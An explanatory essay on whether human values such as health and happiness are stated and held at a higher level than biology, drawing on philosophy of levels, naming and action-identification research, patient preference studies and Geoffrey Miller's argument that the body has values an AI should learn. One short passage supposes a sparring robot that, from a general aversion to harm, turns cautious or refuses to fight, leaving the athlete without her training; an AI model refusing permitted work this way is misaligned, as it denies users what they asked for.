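# Whether human values are more abstract than biology: what people mean when they say they want to be healthy or happy

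## What does it mean to say that values are more abstract than biology?

People often state their values in sentences like "I want to stay healthy" or "I want a happy population," which describe a whole person or a whole society. A biologist could describe the same person by her blood glucose, the filtering rate of her kidneys and the condition of some thirty trillion cells, and a statistician could describe the same society by how many people gave each answer on a happiness survey. People who call values "more abstract than biology" usually mean that "healthy" and "happy" leave out most of this detail because speakers don't want it for its own sake. Whether values are abstract in this sense matters in medicine, where doctors rely largely on measurements, in happiness research, and in AI alignment, the field that tries to build AI systems that act on what people want.

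A woman who wants to stay healthy hasn't specified her glucose level at noon, how much scar tissue her liver may contain, or whether a failing heart valve should be replaced with a metal one or one made of animal tissue. She probably has no view on which bacteria should live in her gut. She also hasn't said how many years she wants to stay healthy, or how much risk to next year's health she would accept to feel better today. A minister who wants a happy population leaves just as much open, and he hasn't mentioned anyone's brain. He could mean that when people rate their happiness from 0 to 10, the average should be high, or that nobody should answer below 4. A town where most people answer 9 and a few answer 1 would meet the first goal but not the second.

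### Levels of description

A level of description is a vocabulary for describing a system, such as that of molecules, organs, whole persons or populations. Changing the vocabulary changes which patterns an observer can find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* retells an example from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, in which a pedestrian in the United States sees a car crash, rushes to a phone and dials 9 and then 1. An observer who describes him as a man who wants help and knows the emergency number can predict that he will dial another 1. A record of only his nerve impulses and muscle contractions would contain far more data, but the rule behind that prediction couldn't be stated in those terms, because the physical events that make up "learning the emergency number" vary without limit and often have nothing in common physiologically.

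The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Levels of Organization in Biology* (2018) lists the levels biologists use, which include atoms, molecules, cells, tissues, organs, organisms, populations and several larger units. The things at each level are composed of things from the level below. No general definition of these levels is widely accepted, and composition sometimes skips a level. Blood counts as a tissue, for example, but some of its direct ingredients, such as water and vitamins, are molecules rather than cells.

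Organisms and populations are on that list. So biology already reaches as high as the person and the society, and values can't sit above all of it. The comparison makes sense only against the finer vocabularies of cells, molecules and laboratory readings, which is what most people who make it seem to have in mind. (Whether "healthy" is itself a biological word is something that philosophers of medicine dispute.)

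The ladder also orders things by composition, which is different from abstraction. Moving from a cell to an organ means moving to a bigger object, whereas moving from "glucose, blood pressure and kidney function all normal" to "healthy" means describing the same person with fewer distinctions. Abstraction, in this sense, is a many-to-one map from detailed states to coarser ones.

### A body with eight states

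Suppose a body has only three measures (blood glucose, blood pressure and kidney function), each either in range or out of range. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible states. Suppose also that "healthy" means at least two measures are in range. No doctor would use this rule, but it shows how different bodily states can all count as healthy.

| Measures in range | Number of states | Description |
|---|---|---|
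| Three | 1 | Healthy |
| Two | 3 | Healthy |
| One | 3 | Not healthy |
| None | 1 | Not healthy |

Four of the eight states count as healthy, so someone who hears that a person is healthy can rule out the other four. They learn something about each measure, but can't be certain of any. If all eight states were equally likely beforehand, the chance that the person's glucose is in range rises from 1/2 to 3/4, because it is in range in three of the four healthy states.

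Someone told only how healthy a person is can't tell which bodily measure, if any, is out of range. The amount of change in the body also doesn't determine how much a person's health changes. If a person's glucose drifts out of range while her blood pressure comes back into range, two measures have changed, but she may be exactly as healthy as before. Another person may lose his health through a change in just one measure.

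The word "healthy" also leaves out how close a person is to illness. A person with all three measures in range can lose any one of them and remain healthy, whereas a person with exactly two in range would become ill if she lost either. Both are healthy today, but someone who wants to *stay* healthy has a good reason to care which of the two she is. A detail that the word for a value omits may therefore still matter as a means of achieving that value.

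Philosophers call one feature of this map supervenience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) uses the slogan "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference". In the toy case, two people who match on all three measures cannot differ in health, though equally healthy people can have different measures.

What supervenes on what is a substantive question, though, as the encyclopedia's example of a perfect forger shows. Her copy of an El Greco matches the original down to the last molecule of pigment, so it must have the same shape and arrangement of colours. It is still a forgery, and still worth much less at auction, because those properties depend on history and other people as well as on the canvas. If health depends partly on a person's surroundings, as some theories of health hold, then two identical bodies could differ in health, and health would supervene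 on the body together with its surroundings. Supervenience also explains less than it may seem to. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Supervenience* describes it as a pattern of covariation, and reports an early worry that such a pattern might only indicate that one thing determines another, without being the determination itself.

The other feature is multiple realizability, the possibility that many different lower-level states each produce the same higher-level state. In the toy case, four bodily states realize "healthy". Most of the literature is about minds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* gives the example of pain, which might go with one type of physical state in a human and another in a Martian or a robot. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, adds that the realizers must differ in a relevant way, which matters for health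 too. Two bodies that differ by one molecule of water differ only trivially, so a heart with its original valve and a heart with a metal one are a better example.

Supervenience means that each detailed state has only one coarse state, so the map from detailed states to coarse states is a mathematical function. Multiple realizability means that this function is not one-to-one.

### What else "abstract" can mean

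So far "abstract" has meant coarse-grained. People also use it for values that apply across many situations, for words with vague boundaries, and for figures that combine data from many individuals. Something can be abstract in one of these senses but not another, and much confusion seems to come from switching between them.

Writers on AI ethics often use "abstract" to mean general. IEAI (2026), an ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, describes a common picture in which preferences are distillations of broader and more abstract concepts. For example, a concern for fairness might become a preference that an AI model avoid offensive stereotypes of marginalized groups. Fairness is more abstract than this preference because it also covers wages, queues and court cases. Generality has little to do with coarse-graining. A man's wish for his headache to be gone before noon concerns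 a single morning, yet an enormous number of brain states would satisfy it.

Vagueness is also different from coarseness. The toy rule is coarse but not vague, because it puts every state on one side or the other, whereas the everyday word "healthy" has no such sharp boundary. If a person's blood pressure rises one unit at a time, there is probably no step at which everyone would agree that she has stopped being healthy. Fine-grained descriptions can be vague too, as when a nurse writes that a patient's glucose is "a bit high".

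Aggregation means combining facts about many individuals into one figure. If four people rate their happiness, the mean is 5 whether they answer 8, 8, 2 and 2 or all answer 5. A mean is many-to-one too, but it discards information about how much each person has. A figure can be an aggregate without being abstract in the coarse-grained sense. For example, a country's average cholesterol is a statistic about molecules in blood.

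"A happy population" involves both operations, and their order can matter. Take three people from the toy case:

- Ann has her glucose and blood pressure in range.
- Ben has his glucose and kidney function in range.
- Cal has nothing in range.

If we first decide whether each person is healthy and then count, two out of three people are healthy. If we instead check whether most people are in range on each measure, only glucose passes, so the population is not healthy by the two-out-of-three rule. The same data lead to opposite verdicts, so a planner who works from population averages can't assume they contain what she would have learned by looking at each person.

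### Three claims that are easy to run together

The statement that values are more abstract than biology can be any of three claims.

- **The wording claim:** people state their values in high-level terms.
- **The content claim:** what people value is itself high-level, so that a change of biological detail that preserves it is no loss.
- **The translation claim:** someone who knows enough about the lower level can work out what a high-level value requires there.

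The claim about wording can be true even when the claim about content is false. A man may say he wants to be healthy and then refuse a metal heart valve that would serve him equally well, because he wants to keep the heart he was born with. He describes his goal in terms of the whole person, but part of what he values is a particular piece of tissue.

It can go the other way too. A man with diabetes may say every morning that he wants his glucose between two numbers, which is about as low-level as everyday speech gets. If his doctor showed him that a different range would keep him just as well for just as long, he might switch without regret. What he valued was being well, and the numbers were his route to it. (The "for just as long" is there because of the problem of margins in the toy case: a swap is a fair test of the content claim only if it preserves the person's prospects along with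 her present state.)

Translation can succeed even when the content claim is false. Suppose a woman asks her clinic to keep her healthy, and means only that her cholesterol should stay below the level at which her father had his heart attack. Laboratory staff who know this can tell her precisely what her wish requires.

The reverse case, where the wording and content claims both hold but translation is still in doubt, matters most for AI. A physiologist could know everything about the eight-state body, including how to move it from any state to any other, without ever having heard of the two-out-of-three rule. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to sort eight states into "healthy" and "not healthy", and she couldn't work out from physiology alone which one a given speaker has in mind.

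She can narrow this down by assuming that bringing a measure into range never makes anyone unhealthy. That leaves 20 sortings, two of which are useless because under one everyone is healthy and under the other nobody is. If she also assumes that the three measures count equally, only three useful rules remain: a person is healthy with at least one measure in range, at least two, or all three. She could then identify the speaker's rule with at most two questions, for example whether a person with two measures in range is healthy and, if so, whether a person with one is. But this result depends on her assumptions about what the speaker means and on the speaker's own answers.

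Even if values supervene on biology, we may not be able to know that by reasoning alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this can be so even when one set of properties supervenes on another as a matter of logical necessity.

Each claim has opponents, or at least people who think it misses the point. Some see little difficulty in translation, because they think we can ask people what they prefer and work out the rest with enough knowledge of bodies and societies. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues against an assumption behind this view, that preferences adequately represent human values, and attributes that assumption to the dominant practice in AI alignment. Others doubt the content claim because they think the body has interests of its own, such as keeping its glucose steady, that people never mention when they say what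 they want.

There may be no single right level at which to look for a person's values. In *Goodhart*, an essay on how AI systems might learn human values, Charlie Steiner argues that anyone who infers preferences must first choose a model of the person, and that several models can fit the same physical facts. The physiologist would then have a problem that asking more questions might not solve, because two of her sortings could agree with everything the speaker has ever said or done and differ only about a state that no one has yet been in.

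## At what level do people state what they want?

The wording claim, that people state their values in high-level terms, is the easiest of the three to test because it only requires a record of what people say. But most of the relevant experiments are about how people name objects and everyday acts, so applying them to words like "healthy" takes some care. The content claim is harder to test because a person's choice of words is only weak evidence of what she would regard as a loss.

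### How people name things

A kitchen chair is also a chair and a piece of furniture, and people usually call it a chair. *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch, Mervis and colleagues, 1976) named this middle level the basic level and defined a basic category as the most inclusive one whose members still have many attributes in common.

To make this more precise they used cue validity, the probability that a thing belongs to a category given that it has some attribute. Adding up the cue validities of the attributes that a category's members share gives a total for the category:

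V(C) = P(C | a₁) + P(C | a₂) + … + P(C | aₙ)

The total can exceed 1, so it isn't itself a probability. Here is how it might come out for chairs, with invented figures:

| Category | Shared attributes and their cue validities | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Furniture | Stands indoors 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Chair | Has a seat 0.7, has a back 0.6, is for sitting on 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Kitchen chair | Has a seat 0.2, has a back 0.2, is for sitting on 0.2, stands in a kitchen 0.1 | 0.7 |

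Furniture has a low total because tables, lamps and chairs have little in common. Kitchen chairs share many features, but other chairs have most of them too, so learning that something has a seat and a back gives you little reason to guess that it is a kitchen chair.

The researchers tested whether real categories are like this using the names of 90 objects from nine taxonomies, including tools, fruit and birds. Each of 200 psychology students saw nine names, all at the same level of abstraction, and had less than two minutes per name to write down every attribute that came to mind. The researchers kept only the attributes that at least six students had listed. Basic categories were the most inclusive ones with a significant number of shared attributes, and in other experiments they were also the first ones that children named. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) recount that people also favored basic-level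 names when they could name objects as they liked.

"Healthy" may be a middle-level word too. Wanting to be healthy is narrower than wanting a good life and broader than wanting kidneys that filter well. Someone who hears that a friend is healthy can still infer a lot, such as that she can climb stairs and isn't in constant pain. This is an extrapolation, because Rosch and colleagues studied only concrete objects. But if it is right, people say "healthy" largely because the word is informative, and they would say it whether or not they cared about the details. Similarly, a customer who asks for a chair may still reject nine of the ten chairs she is shown.

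### One act, several descriptions

Values concern what people are trying to achieve more than how they sort objects. The psychologists Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner developed a theory of how people describe their own actions, called action identification. A woman running round a park could say that she is moving her legs, exercising or getting healthy. Each later description gives the purpose of the one before it, since she moves her legs to exercise and exercises to get healthy.

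In this ordering, a higher-level description of an act is closer to the act's purpose, but it isn't a coarser version of the lower-level description, as it would be in a taxonomy. Every kitchen chair is a chair, but not everyone who exercises is getting healthy (a runner with a stress fracture probably isn't), and people can also get healthy by sleeping more. "Getting healthy" gives the reason for running, which "exercising" leaves out, but it doesn't mention the running itself.

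Vallacher and Wegner also wrote a questionnaire, the Behavior Identification Form, which lists 25 activities and offers two descriptions of each. For locking a door, the options are "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house". *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments using the questionnaire, with 11,775 participants in 27 countries and regions. Depending on the experiment and condition, participants chose the more abstract description for between 37% and 65% of the activities. So people show no overwhelming preference for describing the acts on this list by their purposes, though the proportion would presumably change with a different list.

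Another problem with the questionnaire is that its abstract descriptions tend to sound better. A separate group that compared the descriptions judged the abstract ones more positive by about three quarters of a standard deviation, and participants in the main experiments chose an abstract description more often when it sounded better. The same problem probably affects talk about values. A patient who says "I want to be healthy" instead of "I want less plaque in my arteries" may also be choosing the more attractive phrase.

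People also adopt high-level descriptions that others suggest. In *The emergence of action*, Wegner describes an experiment with 61 undergraduates, some of whom first thought about the details of going to college, such as studying. These students became more willing to agree with an article claiming that going to college really amounts to improving one's sex life or, in another version, impairing it.

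In the other experiment in *The emergence of action*, people drank coffee from either a normal cup or an unwieldy one that made them attend to the mechanics of drinking. Those with the unwieldy cups more readily accepted the experimenters' suggestion, which was either that drinking coffee was a way to seek stimulation or that it was a way to avoid it. They then turned the music they were hearing up or down to match. Something as trivial as the shape of a cup can therefore change the level at which people describe an act, and that description can change what they go on to want.

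### Distant goals

People usually talk about health in connection with the years ahead. Construal level theory, an influential theory developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, predicts that this alone would make their language more abstract. It holds that people think more abstractly about things that are less likely or further away in time or space, and about people less like themselves. Someone invited to a wedding next year might think about love and celebration. On the night before, they might think about what to wear. The theory would explain why a healthy forty-year-old talks about "staying well" and a patient on the morning of an operation asks where the needle will go.

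Liberman and Trope tested the part about time in 1998. They asked 32 people to imagine doing 19 activities from the Behavior Identification Form, tomorrow or next year. People who imagined next year chose more of the abstract descriptions, and the two groups' averages were almost one standard deviation apart (d = 0.92). Calderon and colleagues repeated this experiment and a later one about distance in space, and designed two more for the other kinds of distance. Seventy-eight laboratories took part, and each experiment had almost 3,000 participants.

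| Distance | Original d | d in the new experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Space | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Likelihood | no direct original | 0.03 |
| Similarity to oneself | no direct original | −0.27 |

Moving the activities from tomorrow to next year raised the average number of abstract choices from 9.09 to 9.41 out of 19. The negative result for similarity seems to come from the flattering wording of the abstract options, because participants gave nicer descriptions of people who resembled them. When the researchers controlled for this, the effect fell to 0.006, while the effect of time rose slightly, to 0.12. They calculated that a new experiment would need 4,927 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.08. The median sample in earlier work was 70. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2020) had already failed twice to find the effect of likelihood, with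 115 and 120 participants, compared with 20 and 34 in the original studies.

Defenders of the theory dispute this in a published reply, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*. They argue that the laboratories included many participants who were inattentive or weren't native speakers of the language used, and that some translations lost the point of the original materials. They also report an effect of time in both a reanalysis and a new study. Inattention doesn't seem to explain the whole gap, though. About 17% of participants failed a check that they had understood the instructions, and when the researchers excluded such people from the experiment on time, the estimate stayed at 0.08, although its margin of error then included zero. There may well be an effect of time, but on this questionnaire it looks too small to explain why people say "healthy" when they talk about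 their future.

The reply also gives the reasoning behind the theory, which is that higher-level constructs change less over distance. This reasoning is useful even if the measured effect is tiny. A woman planning for her eighties doesn't know which of her organs will give her trouble or which drugs will exist by then, so a general goal is about the only one she can sensibly hold. She therefore has a reason to speak generally even if she cares a great deal about the details.

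### What people write when nobody asks about their values

In experiments and surveys, people choose among words a researcher has written, so conversations with AI models offer a less artificial record. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) began with 700,000 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 in which Claude's replies relied more on interpretation than on facts. A version of Claude then read these and listed the values in them as short labels.

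The model counted only human values that users stated explicitly. If a user choosing between a resort and a campground wrote that a family reunion should strengthen "our family bonds", the model would record "family bonds". It would not record "economic inclusivity" just because the user mentioned what each place cost. The researchers used this rule to protect users' privacy. They found 2,483 distinct human values. The most common were authenticity (in 3.8% of the conversations), efficiency (2.6%) and clarity (2.2%).

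These labels are abstract, but the method tends to make them so. If a user writes "stop using such long words", the method might record that they value clarity and lose the concrete request. The researchers also removed anything that appeared in only one or a few conversations, again for privacy, and this is most likely to exclude unusual, concrete wishes. The list also reflects what people use Claude for rather than what they care about most in life, so professionalism and directness are in the top ten and health isn't.

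The model found no explicit human value in 54.9% of the sampled conversations. These users presumably still wanted something, such as a better cover letter, and they asked for it. The wording claim therefore seems to hold when people talk about their values, but much of the time people state what they want without mentioning a value.

Psychologists who study values directly often define them as abstract. *Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) follows the psychologist Shalom Schwartz in describing human values as "stable, abstract goals". Schwartz's theory identifies ten basic values, such as security and power. A survey that starts from this definition can compare people's priorities, but it can't show that values are abstract.

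Schwartz's original survey asks people to rate how important being "healthy" is as a guiding principle in their lives, and defines it as not being sick physically or mentally. Schwartz leaves the item out when he calculates scores for the ten basic values, because he thinks it has several meanings and expresses more than one of those values. This makes it hard to treat "healthy" as the name of a single high-level value. One person may rate it highly because he fears illness, and another because she wants to keep climbing mountains.

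### Asking why

An interviewer can separate these two people by asking each of them why health matters. The marketing researcher Jonathan Gutman helped to turn this into a method called laddering, in which the interviewer starts with a feature of a product that the customer prefers and keeps asking why it is important. A man who prefers sugar-free drinks might answer as follows:

- He wants less sugar because it keeps his glucose steady.
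- He wants steady glucose because high glucose could damage his eyes.
- He wants to keep his sight so that he can go on reading to his granddaughter.

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney uses the same question to separate means objectives from fundamental objectives. An objective is a means if a person wants it only because it helps bring about something else, and it is fundamental, at least for the decision at hand, if her best answer is that it simply matters. For the man with the drinks, steady glucose is clearly a means. He never uses the word "health", but his health seems to be a means as well.

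This gets closer to the content claim than counting abstract words does, because people can usually give up a means without regret if they get what they wanted it for. But a fundamental want needn't be abstract. A man may want to read to his granddaughter for its own sake, and that is much more specific than health. Hardly anybody wants efficiency for its own sake, even though it is abstract.

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) use this distinction to define values as criteria for choosing that are not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend needs it to be open, but she *values* its being intimate enough for a real conversation. The researchers had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about how an AI should respond to difficult requests, including one about abortion. They consider single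 words like "freedom" too uninformative to guide a model. Their interviews produced criteria such as whether the advice helps a person see her life through the eyes of someone older, where a survey might have recorded "tradition". Asking what mattered in itself made the answers longer and more specific.

However, laddering biases people toward abstract answers. Each "why?" asks for a more general purpose, so a person who wants to be a good interviewee will supply one even if she never had it in mind. Wegner's students readily accepted a purpose that came from an article. If an interviewer kept asking "how?" instead, the same people would end up talking about glucose and needles again.

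### What changes a patient's mind

Choices are a better test than interviews, and some medical choices have very high stakes. In *Understanding the treatment preferences of seriously ill patients*, Fried and colleagues (2002) questioned 226 people aged 60 or over whose life expectancy was limited by cancer, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The researchers asked each person whether they would accept a treatment if the alternative was to die of the disease.

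When the treatment was easy to undergo and would restore their current health, 98.7% of patients (223 people) said they would accept it. Of those 223, 74.4% (166 people) would refuse treatment if it left them with severe functional impairment, and 88.8% (198 people) would refuse if it left them with severe cognitive impairment. Most of these patients evidently cared about the kind of life they would have after treatment, not only about surviving, and the kind of life someone has is a fact about the whole person.

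The patients' preferences also didn't differ by diagnosis. This fits the content claim fairly well, since it suggests they cared less about which organ was failing than about how they would live afterwards. But with 226 people across three diseases, the researchers could have missed a moderate difference.

They also varied the risk of a bad outcome. Fewer people accepted treatment as the risk rose, and the drop was larger when the risk was of impairment than when it was of death. Without treatment the patients would die anyway, so they had relatively little to lose by accepting a risk of dying from it. The larger drop therefore doesn't show that they feared impairment more than death.

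None of this tests the content claim directly, because a direct test would keep the patient's life the same and change only the biology, as in the example of the two heart valves. In the study's closest comparison, the treatment would still restore people's current health but would involve a longer hospital stay, more tests and more invasive procedures. Of the 223 people, 25 (11.2%) would no longer accept it.

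Those 25 people show that patients care about the method of treatment as well as its result. Many people have concrete preferences like this, such as avoiding needles or being able to walk to the bathroom unaided. These preferences count against a strong form of the wording claim, that people state their wants only in broad terms. But they barely weaken the content claim, because having a needle in your arm and walking unaided are things a whole person experiences or does. Someone who hates needles would probably be happy with a tablet that put the same molecules into her blood.

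A better counterexample is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion. A doctor can't remove his objection by promising that the transfusion will make him well, or that it won't hurt, because he objects to taking in blood. The biological detail matters to him in its own right, though for religious reasons rather than because of what the blood does in his body.

### Preferences that form in the asking

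All of these methods assume that people have preferences before anyone asks about them. Research on constructed preferences, much of it by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, suggests that people often work out what they prefer while answering. In their best-known experiments, people compared a bet with a good chance of a small win to one with a poor chance of a large win. Many people chose the safer bet and then put a higher price on the riskier one. A single fixed ranking couldn't produce both answers, so how the experimenters asked must have shaped at least one of them.

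The coffee experiment suggests the same thing, since people acted on a purpose they had only just acquired. The interviews by Klingefjord and colleagues are harder to interpret. Participants said they left with a clearer idea of what mattered to them. The chatbot may have helped them notice values they already had, or they may have formed some values during the interview.

Even people's settled reasons may not be what drives their behaviour. Mazar and Wood (2022), in *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, studied helping behaviour in 809 adults and coffee drinking in 112 college students. Habit predicted what people did at least as well as inner states such as mood, yet people tended to overlook it when explaining their behaviour. A man who says he runs every Tuesday to stay healthy may run mainly out of habit.

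This makes it hard to interpret what people leave out. A woman who wants to stay healthy and has never mentioned heart valves may not care what hers is made of. Or she may have no preference yet, and form a strong one when a surgeon tells her she might hear a metal valve click. The surgeon could describe life with each valve, ask which she would choose, and ask again a week later in different words. If her answers agree, he has some reason to think the preference is hers and not a product of how he asked, though she may still have formed it in his office.

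## Does the body have values of its own?

A patient can tell a surgeon which heart valve she prefers, but she can't state a preference about the thousands of bodily processes she has never heard of. In a 2022 essay, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that many of these processes have goals, that the goals amount to values, and that AI researchers overlook them because they consider only preferences in the brain. If he is right, the content claim is at best incomplete, because a person would value steady glucose as well as a healthy life.

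### The thermostat argument

A thermostat turns on the heating when a room falls below a set temperature. Someone who couldn't see the setting could work it out by noting when the heating came on. Miller thinks that in this sense a thermostat has a goal, even though it feels nothing. He thinks the body is full of similar mechanisms, which biologists call homeostatic. When blood glucose rises after a meal, the pancreas releases insulin, which makes muscle and fat take up glucose. When glucose falls too low, the pancreas releases glucagon, which makes the liver release glucose into the blood. Miller thinks biologists can infer the body's preferences from what these mechanisms do, much as an economist infers a shopper's preferences from her purchases.

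People are unaware of most of these mechanisms. Miller points out that if they could sense them all, nobody would have needed to dissect corpses to learn anatomy. But AI developers mostly teach their systems what people want through speech, typing and other movements that the brain controls, so a system that learned only from these would miss the body's goals. To learn those goals, Miller thinks the system would need a detailed evolutionary account of what the parts of the body are for, and perhaps sensors that monitor the organs directly. He thinks developers should wait if human-level general AI is likely to arrive before biologists have that account.

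Miller also argues that because the brain makes up only about 2% of the body's weight and 0.5% of its cells, an AI that followed only the brain might leave 99% of the body unrepresented. It's hard to take this as more than a provocation. The body carries roughly as many bacteria as human cells, so representing it by cell count would give bacteria about half the influence over how a person lives.

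Miller also ran a Twitter poll. Of the 1,553 respondents, 35% thought that human bodies literally have unconscious values and preferences, 40% thought they don't, and 9% thought they do only metaphorically. About 1% of Miller's followers took part, and he warns against treating the result as serious data, since his typical follower is a centrist American man. Even a representative poll would only show how people use the word "values", not whether bodies have them.

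### From goals to values

Few people took up the argument at first. *Embodied cognition is a hot topic in cognitive science*, a forum post that nominated the essay as underrated, noted that the essay had received one comment, three words long. Ryan Dobson, a reader, wrote one of the few substantial replies. He granted that a thermostat has goals but not that it understands them. He cited the philosopher John Searle, who argues that such machines lack intentionality, the capacity of thoughts to be about something.

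Miller distinguished teleology from teleonomy in the discussion of his essay. He used "teleology" for the mistake of projecting purposes onto inanimate matter, such as saying that a river wants to reach the sea. Teleonomy is goal-directedness produced by natural selection. The pancreas releases insulin because ancestors whose pancreases did so left more descendants, and this would be true even if nobody had thought about it.

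Miller's distinction is a good answer to the objection that biologists merely imagine the body's goals. But it doesn't make those goals values, because a tumour has goals of the same kind. Cancer cells that divide quickly and evade the immune system leave more descendants within the body, so selection shapes them too, and Miller himself says they have selfish agendas. Hardly anyone thinks an AI should help the tumour. Siding with the immune system requires a reason that doesn't apply equally to the cancer, and the obvious one is that the immune system keeps the patient alive and well.

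High blood pressure raises a similar problem. When a person's blood pressure stays high for a long time, the sensors that help regulate it adjust to the new level and help keep it there. By the thermostat standard, his body now prefers a pressure that may give him a stroke. A doctor who prescribes a drug to lower it is overriding that preference, but few patients would say she is ignoring their values.

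### What a general goal can cover

Dobson also thinks the body's goals matter only because a person's experience depends on her body. If so, an AI might need only a general instruction to protect the body as a vital part of that experience, and could learn the biology for itself.

Miller's example of the microbiome, the microbes living in and on the body, seems to support Dobson. Miller warns that an AI that ignored these microbes wouldn't serve human interests, and mentions Barry Marshall, who showed in the 1980s that the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* can cause ulcers. But a patient with an ulcer wanted her stomach to stop hurting both before and after Marshall's discovery. After it, her doctor knew to give her antibiotics. These kill the bacterium, so he evidently wasn't trying to serve the interests of every microbe in her stomach.

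The body's defences against cancer are a similar case. They hold mutated cells in check every day without anyone noticing. If a man doesn't want to die of cancer, that gives an AI a reason to protect these defences, even if he has never heard of them.

Other cases need much more detail. Miller imagines a woman training for a jiu-jitsu competition who tells her robot sparring partner to attack as hard as it can. She is exaggerating, so the robot has to know how much pressure on an elbow will make her give in and how much will damage the joint. Dobson suggests that a robot with a general aversion to hurting people could be cautious or refuse to fight. But then she wouldn't get her training. The robot needs to understand the biomechanics to give her what she wants, though she values the training and an undamaged arm, not a particular force on a ligament.

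Miller's example of a self-driving car arguably counts against his view. If a crash were unavoidable, he would want the car to protect his eyes, brain and hands, because he is a professor, while a dancer might care more about her knees, ankles and spine. His knees presumably regulate and repair themselves much as hers do. Their priorities differ because they do different work, and an AI couldn't learn those priorities by studying their knees.

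Miller's case is stronger when he writes about knowledge. Doctors who bled feverish patients wanted them to recover but harmed many of them. An AI with the right general goal could make similar mistakes while it was still learning. Dobson concedes that a complete understanding of the body would be best.

### When a patient can't speak, or refuses help

A general goal helps less when the person has never stated one. Miller lists people who are asleep, under anaesthetic or in a coma, people with dementia, and infants who can't yet talk. Someone who is asleep has already told people what she wants and can tell them again when she wakes. A man in a coma may have left instructions, or have a family who know what he would have said. But an infant has never expressed a view about her health, so her parents must decide what is good for her, and her temperature, weight and crying are some of the best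 evidence they have. They treat these as signs of how she is doing, not as values held by her organs.

Miller also accepts that researchers don't plan to write human values into an AI by hand and mostly hope that it will pick them up implicitly. But he asks which values they mean, and how they could know that one method works for every kind of value without considering the whole range. The question is fair even if livers have no values. For example, developers who tested a medical AI only on requests from alert adults would have little idea how it would treat a baby.

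The hardest cases are when a person's words conflict with her survival. Miller describes a teenager with anorexia who says she shouldn't eat today, while her slow heartbeat and low blood pressure suggest she may soon die. He asks whether an AI should follow her statement or her body. Most people would probably want it to get her treated. But a prisoner on hunger strike may be in the same physical state, and the World Medical Association tells doctors not to force-feed a hunger striker who is competent to refuse. Physical state can't be the reason doctors treat these two people differently. They ask whether the refusal is a considered choice or a symptom of an illness that distorts the person's judgement.

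Miller's own examples also show that the body's struggle to live doesn't by itself settle what an AI should do. He suggests that an AI might side with a suicidal student's body and urge him to call his mother. But he also thinks we might want an AI to honour the living will of a dying patient in severe pain, even though the patient's body is fighting just as hard to survive.

These cases don't show that stated preferences are enough, because what the girl says she wants is a bad guide to her good. Whoever looks after her needs some other idea of what is good for her. Evolutionary biology might seem able to supply one, since it explains what hearts and stomachs are for.

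### What selection favours

Natural selection favours traits that help organisms leave more descendants, and it favours health only as far as health helps with that. In 1957 the biologist George Williams pointed out that a gene could therefore spread even if it damaged people later in life. He imagined a gene that helps calcium harden the bones in youth but later deposits calcium in the arteries.

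With invented numbers, suppose that people who carry such a gene have 2.1 children on average, that everyone else has 2.0, and that all the carriers' children inherit it. The gene kills its carriers at 65 instead of 80, long after they have had their children. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows each generation by a factor of

2.1 / 2.0 = 1.05

and over 50 generations it grows by 1.05⁵⁰, or about 11.5 times. The 15 lost years don't appear in the calculation at all. (They would if grandparents in their late sixties helped their grandchildren to survive, but even then selection would count only the help.)

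In pregnancy, even blood glucose may have no single level that "the body" is trying to reach. A fetus inherits only half of its mother's genes, so selection can favour fetal traits that take more from her than is good for her. The biologist David Haig used this to explain diabetes in pregnancy. Hormones from the placenta make the mother's tissues respond less to insulin, which leaves more glucose in her blood for the fetus. Her pancreas compensates by producing more insulin, and if it can't produce enough, she becomes diabetic. Two evolved mechanisms are pushing her blood glucose in opposite directions. Miller includes pregnancy among his examples because its outcome matters enormously to mothers, but that is a reason to care about what mothers want.

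People also block evolved functions on purpose. A woman who takes the contraceptive pill usually stops her ovaries from doing what they evolved to do, which is release eggs, and she may be better off for it. Miller briefly considers whether AI should instead serve the interests of the cells in the testes and ovaries because, from a gene's point of view, the rest of the body exists to serve them. Such an AI would have to count a long, happy and childless life as a failure.

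Biological function is a useful first guide to what will harm someone. A person whose kidneys stop filtering her blood will soon be ill, whatever her plans are. The philosopher Christopher Boorse defines health in terms of biological function. But a doctor who knows what an organ evolved to do still has to ask whether that is good for this patient.

### Where a value comes from and what it is about

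Much of this debate confuses a value's origin with its content. Parents probably love their children because ancestors who did so left more descendants. They want their children to be safe and happy, and adoptive parents want the same for children who carry none of their genes. The origin of this value is biological, but its content is about a whole person. The Jehovah's Witness who refuses a transfusion learned his objection from a religious community, though it concerns a bodily tissue. Finding a biological origin for people's values therefore neither supports nor refutes the content claim.

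However, a value's origins may affect how far we should trust it. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, examine what evolutionary debunking arguments mean for AI alignment. These arguments use the evolutionary origins of values to question whether people have good grounds for holding them. For instance, if favouring one's own tribe helped our ancestors reproduce whether or not it was right, the fact that it feels right is weak evidence that it is. An evolutionary explanation of a value can therefore be a reason to doubt it as well as to take it seriously.

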